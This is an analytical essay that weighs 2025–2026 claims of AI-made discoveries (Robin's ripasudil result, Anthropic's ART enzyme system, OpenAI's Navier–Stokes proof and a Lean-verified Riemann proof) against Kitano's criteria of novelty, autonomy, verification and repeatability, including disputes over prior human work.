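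Robin made a large contribution by supplying the hypothesis and much of the analysis, but people chose the disease, and its data analysis agent depended heavily on prompts from specialists. The experiments show that ripasudil affects cells in a dish, but only clinical trials could show whether it slows the loss of sight. One success with one disease is also weak evidence that Robin could succeed with another.

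### A repeating pattern beside a viral gene

On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced the first result from its own biology laboratory. In *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), the company wrote that Claude had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists".

According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, scientists asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA for "interesting new examples" of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours. They collected more than 200,000 genes for such enzymes, identified about 3,500 candidate systems and picked 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a row of short repeats next to one of these genes, in a virus that infects bacteria. A second gene nearby coded for a protein of unknown function.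 The arrangement resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

This search came closer than the others to Kitano's exploration-driven search, because nobody told the agents what to find. The agents still relied on judgement to choose about one gene in 10,000 for further study.

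Parts of the system were already known. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) traces the enzyme to the genome of a virus called MarsHill, which researchers had isolated from American pig farms and described in 2021. They had identified the enzyme and proposed an RNA molecule that might go with it, but had not described the repeats or the partner gene. The pattern had been available in the published sequence for five years.

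Anthropic also tested how well seven of its models could describe the system from the same DNA. When the team pasted the sequence directly into the prompt, the four most capable models noticed the repeats in at least 90 per cent of attempts. When the team supplied it in files, along with analysis software, one model's success rate fell to 32 per cent. In 39 per cent of its attempts, that model never read a stretch of DNA long enough to contain more than one repeat. More tools can therefore make a model less likely to notice something unexpected, which Haldane says discoveries often depend on.

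The laboratory results are modest. Anthropic's scientists reanalysed data from a 2022 experiment on a related virus and found many small RNAs from the repeats. They found small RNAs again when they put the repeats into *E. coli*. But they have not shown that the enzyme works or that it uses these RNAs, according to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus* (2026). They published the results as a preprint, before peer review. In Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, the company says its first experiments suggest that ART might be programmable, as CRISPR is, but more experiments are needed to confirm this.

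### Four years of unpublished work

Within days, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had already found the same system. He told elDiarioAR that they had identified and characterised these sequences in 2022 and called them "jumbotrons" because they occur in very large viruses. He classifies them as retrons, a known type of reverse transcriptase system, and rejects the comparison with CRISPR. The group had not published the work, but Mestre had used Claude extensively for his research. elDiarioAR's *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas* quotes him as saying that Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, shared laboratory folders and emails with collaborators.

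Mestre admits that he cannot prove Anthropic used his material. He says information from his group may have reached the model through training, but he thinks it more likely that the company's scientists knew more, and guided the search more closely, than the word "autonomous" implies. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) brought the dispute to a wide audience.

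The test with seven models counts somewhat against the idea that Claude needed Mestre's drafts, since several models could spot the repeats from the DNA alone. But the testers had already selected the right stretch of DNA, so the experiment doesn't show how an agent came to look there. A more informative test would repeat the whole search with a model that Anthropic finished training before Mestre first shared his work. King's proposal to restrict a machine to knowledge from before a certain date would be useful here, provided the date also applied to private data.

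The people who instructed the system were also experts. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, pointed out that four of the six authors were senior molecular biologists and domain experts. He thinks AI agents are good at "grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field". Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed. The system was given a broad direction and had to judge what was interesting, which he called a real shift from analysing a dataset on request.

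If Mestre is right about his own results, ART fails King's strict test of novelty because people had the idea first. The machine might still have found it independently, as scientists often do when they work on the same problem. Outsiders can't settle this from publications alone. They would need to know what was in the training data, what instructions the scientists wrote and what each agent read, and most of that information belongs to the company.

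### A fluid that speeds up without limit

OpenAI had made a much larger claim two weeks earlier, about the Navier–Stokes equations. These describe how liquids and gases move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, they are:

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + ν∇²u + f

∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each point, t is time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity (how strongly the fluid resists flowing) and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The second term describes how the fluid carries its own motion along, which can make small swirls stronger. The viscosity term smooths them out. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", with its speed becoming infinite in a finite time.

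A limit on the fluid's total energy cannot rule out ever smaller and faster swirls. A swirl half as wide and twice as fast has an eighth of the volume and four times the energy per unit of volume, so it has half the energy overall. After ten such steps, it would be 1,024 times as fast with 1/1,024 of the energy.

The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The institute accepts either a proof that smooth flows last forever without an outside force or a proof that they can break down, with or without one. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof of breakdown, in which a smooth force drives a fluid from rest until a vortex shrinks and spins faster without limit. The proof does not establish whether a flow can break down without such a force.

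OpenAI's staff took up the problem after hearing a rumour on 1 September that somebody had solved two of the Millennium problems. They set an unreleased model to work on all six that remained. "We didn't expect it to solve any," the researcher Noam Brown said, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). The effort grew from about 100 agents to as many as 10,000, which exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced a Navier-Stokes proof after 88 hours. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimates from OpenAI's public prices that the successful search cost $6–10 million.

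According to Kristjan Port in *Matemaatika kuulsaimaid miljonipreemiaid ei taha mitte keegi*, a few mathematicians coordinated the work but did not shape its content as experts. If that is accurate, the machine did nearly all of the thinking between the statement of the problem and the proof, a far larger share than in any of the biological discoveries.

### How the proof was checked, and who was already close

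The agents spent another 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step of an argument. The code compiled, and Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University told NPR that mathematicians seemed to agree the proof was correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026), published three days after OpenAI's claim, calls the problem "apparently" settled and the institute's process "deliberately unhurried".

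People were also close to a solution. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent nearly a year on closely related problems using AI tools, including OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster asked whether their drafts in Codex could have influenced OpenAI's model. OpenAI replied in September that its researchers and agents had not seen the work before publication, but that it couldn't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. It later said an internal investigation had confirmed that Buckmaster's prompts could not have influenced the system, even through training, according to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*.

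The dispute resembles Mestre's but weakens this claim less. A verified proof is correct wherever its ideas came from, and Buckmaster and Alpöge had not published this theorem themselves. The dispute still makes the machine's contribution harder to measure, because the decisive step might draw on human work that no one else has seen.

The proof also did little to help people understand fluids. Gómez-Serrano said that the 166-page paper was "not written for humans", and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard found it very difficult to extract any understanding from it. OpenAI's paper had not yet met Donald Michie's standard, which is that people can do something new with an explanation. In a public statement, Maynard and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, criticised the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians.

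### Hundreds more manuscripts

In October OpenAI released more than 700 further papers by its model, on hundreds of problems. They included advances on three of the five remaining Millennium problems but solved none. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, wrote that the advance on the Riemann hypothesis would have earned a human "an instant Fields Medal", according to Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out*.

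These papers are the best evidence of repeatability so far. If even a tenth of them are correct and new, the model has made more than 70 original contributions, which luck could not explain. But to estimate its success rate, mathematicians would need to know how many problems it failed to solve.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous claim came from Alpöge on 20 November. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about the zeta function:

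ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

The formula works when the real part of the complex number s is greater than 1, and mathematicians can extend it to other values. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that at all the remaining zeros, the real part of s is exactly 1/2. If so, the prime numbers stay as close as possible to their expected distribution. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate is off by about 38,000. If the hypothesis is true, the error can't be more than about 1.1 million.

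Computers had already checked trillions of zeros and found them all consistent with the Riemann hypothesis. Exhaustive testing of the kind Kitano recommends could find a counterexample to a claim like this, but it can't prove the claim, because there are infinitely many zeros to check.

Alpöge worked with an unreleased version of Claude for about six weeks. He supplied the initial strategy, and Claude later contributed several surprising and critical steps. He says in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and that he had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics.

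He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code, along with a four-page note. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after members of the Lean community had checked four things:

1. The formal statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had examined it.
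2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors.
3. The code proves that statement and not an easier one. Two independent tools compared them.
4. Every step is valid. Several proof checkers, some in other programming languages, accepted the proof.

unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published his own check of the proof. He confirmed that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof adds no unproven assumptions. It also covers a broader version of the Riemann hypothesis, for a family of related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

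This is much stronger verification than any of the biological claims has received. It is also firmer than the verification of OpenAI's proof, according to a BBC report summarised in UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize*. But nobody has read the whole Riemann proof. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take one person, working 2,000 hours a year, almost 24 years. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has drafted an explanation of the methods, but by December no journal had published a complete account that people could follow, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

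Claude's share of the credit is harder to judge than the proof. According to Alpöge, Claude supplied decisive steps, but a professional mathematician chose the problem and pointed Claude towards a promising approach. Under King's criteria, Claude made a large contribution with limited autonomy. The looser test proposed by Wei and colleagues fits this case better because a team of humans and machines can pass it.

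Alpöge and Buckmaster also posted a 79-page paper on 20 November claiming a Navier–Stokes blow-up with no outside force. They had not yet released the numerical data that others need to check a key step. If the result holds, it will answer the question that OpenAI's proof left open.

### The claims compared

| Claim | Novelty | Machine contribution | Autonomy | Verification | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
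| Ripasudil for dry macular degeneration | New pairing of a known drug and a disease | Hypothesis and data analysis | People chose the disease and ran the experiments | Tests on cells | One disease |
| ART | Disputed, as the Copenhagen group reports finding it in 2022 | Noticed the repeats | People chose the type of enzyme, and agents chose which leads to follow | Repeats produce RNA, but their function is unknown | One system |
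| Navier–Stokes with an outside force | New theorem on which people were closing in | Proof and Lean code | People chose the problem and coordinated the agents | Lean code compiles, and Clay's process continues | One of six problems tried |
| OpenAI's October manuscripts | Varies by paper | Proofs and text | Agents worked on problems people had already posed | Mathematicians had only begun to study them in October | Hundreds of problems, with an unknown number of failures |
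| Riemann hypothesis | New theorem | Shared with Alpöge | A mathematician set the strategy and worked with Claude throughout | Several independent checkers | One problem, with a second claim awaiting checks |

The Navier–Stokes proof comes closest to meeting the challenge, because it combines an important result with little apparent human help. The Riemann proof is a greater achievement and is better verified, but a mathematician was involved throughout. Neither satisfies King's demand for documented autonomy, which would require a full record, open to outside inspection, of what people and machines did.

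### Biology as the first field

Kitano's reasons for starting with biomedicine explain why people want help there, but they don't mean machines will succeed there first. Mathematics suited machines better because its problems have exact statements, a failed attempt uses no cells or chemicals, and a computer can check a finished proof within about a day. A drug for an eye disease needs years of trials after someone has the right idea. Kitano's comparison with Go therefore fits mathematics better than biomedicine.

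Biology did come first. Adam tested its hypotheses about yeast in the 2000s, and FutureHouse announced Robin's result in May 2025, more than a year before OpenAI's proof. Kitano would have been right if the challenge were about discoveries of any rank, but mathematics is well ahead in those of the highest rank.

Alfred Nobel did not endow a prize for mathematics, but Kitano treats the prize as a symbol for the level of discovery, and his 2021 article includes mathematics. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would surely meet that standard for importance. If the challenge requires an actual Nobel Prize, a machine will have to do comparable work in physics, chemistry or medicine, or prove a theorem that changes one of those fields.

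### Where the time goes

Kitano expects experiments to limit the pace of discovery, and ART is evidence for this. The agents found the pattern in less than a day. When Anthropic's scientists announced it, they had still not worked out what it does, and they now face slow laboratory work. Sudre told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that most of the effort goes into turning a curious pattern into something people can use. Yuval Elani of Imperial College London thinks robots are not close to doing the awkward, one-off experiments that a good student does almost instinctively. Faster searches will therefore produce a growing queue of patterns for people to investigate.

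In mathematics, the delay comes after a proof is found, when people try to understand it. OpenAI's agents took 105 hours to find and formalise their proof, but mathematicians were still struggling with the paper two weeks after its release. An automated laboratory would help with ART but would not shorten this delay.

### One system for the whole process

In each of these projects, people or other tools did part of the work that Kitano assigns to an AI Scientist. Claude had some freedom to decide what was interesting in the search for ART, but people did the experiments. Robin planned and interpreted experiments but could not perform them. OpenAI's agents found and checked a proof, but people had chosen the problem, and the agents explained the proof badly.

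Between them, these systems covered most of the research process except laboratory work, but they did not solve King's problem of making the parts work together. Mathematical research has fewer stages, which probably helps explain why machines have made more progress there.

Kitano allows an AI Scientist to include human experts, which could change this assessment, since Alpöge and Claude together might count as one. On that reading, an AI Scientist has already made a discovery of the highest rank, but its human member set the strategy, which is the ability Kitano's second goal most requires of the machine.

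### How soon anyone can judge

The Millennium problems were known to be important before anyone solved them. The Clay institute chose them in 2000 because generations of mathematicians had tried and failed to solve them. Part of the value of the Riemann proof was also immediate, because many published theorems assume the hypothesis and are now fully proved. But importance is easy to judge in these cases because people had selected the questions in advance. If a machine chose its own question, as Kitano's second goal requires, there would be no such list to show that the question was important.

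Formal recognition will take longer. The Clay institute will consider a solution only after it has been in print for at least two years and mathematicians generally accept it. OpenAI doesn't intend to claim the prize. The institute hasn't decided whether it could award it to Alpöge, and its president, Martin Bridson, noted that its rules date from "a pre-AI era". The Nobel committees would face a similar problem.

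ART is at the other extreme, because no one can yet tell whether it is important. Biologists noticed CRISPR's repeats in 1987 and turned the system into a gene-editing tool in 2012. Two of the tool's developers won a Nobel Prize in 2020. Most odd patterns in DNA never lead to anything comparable. If ART did, and also took 33 years, the prize would come in 2059, nine years after Kitano's deadline.
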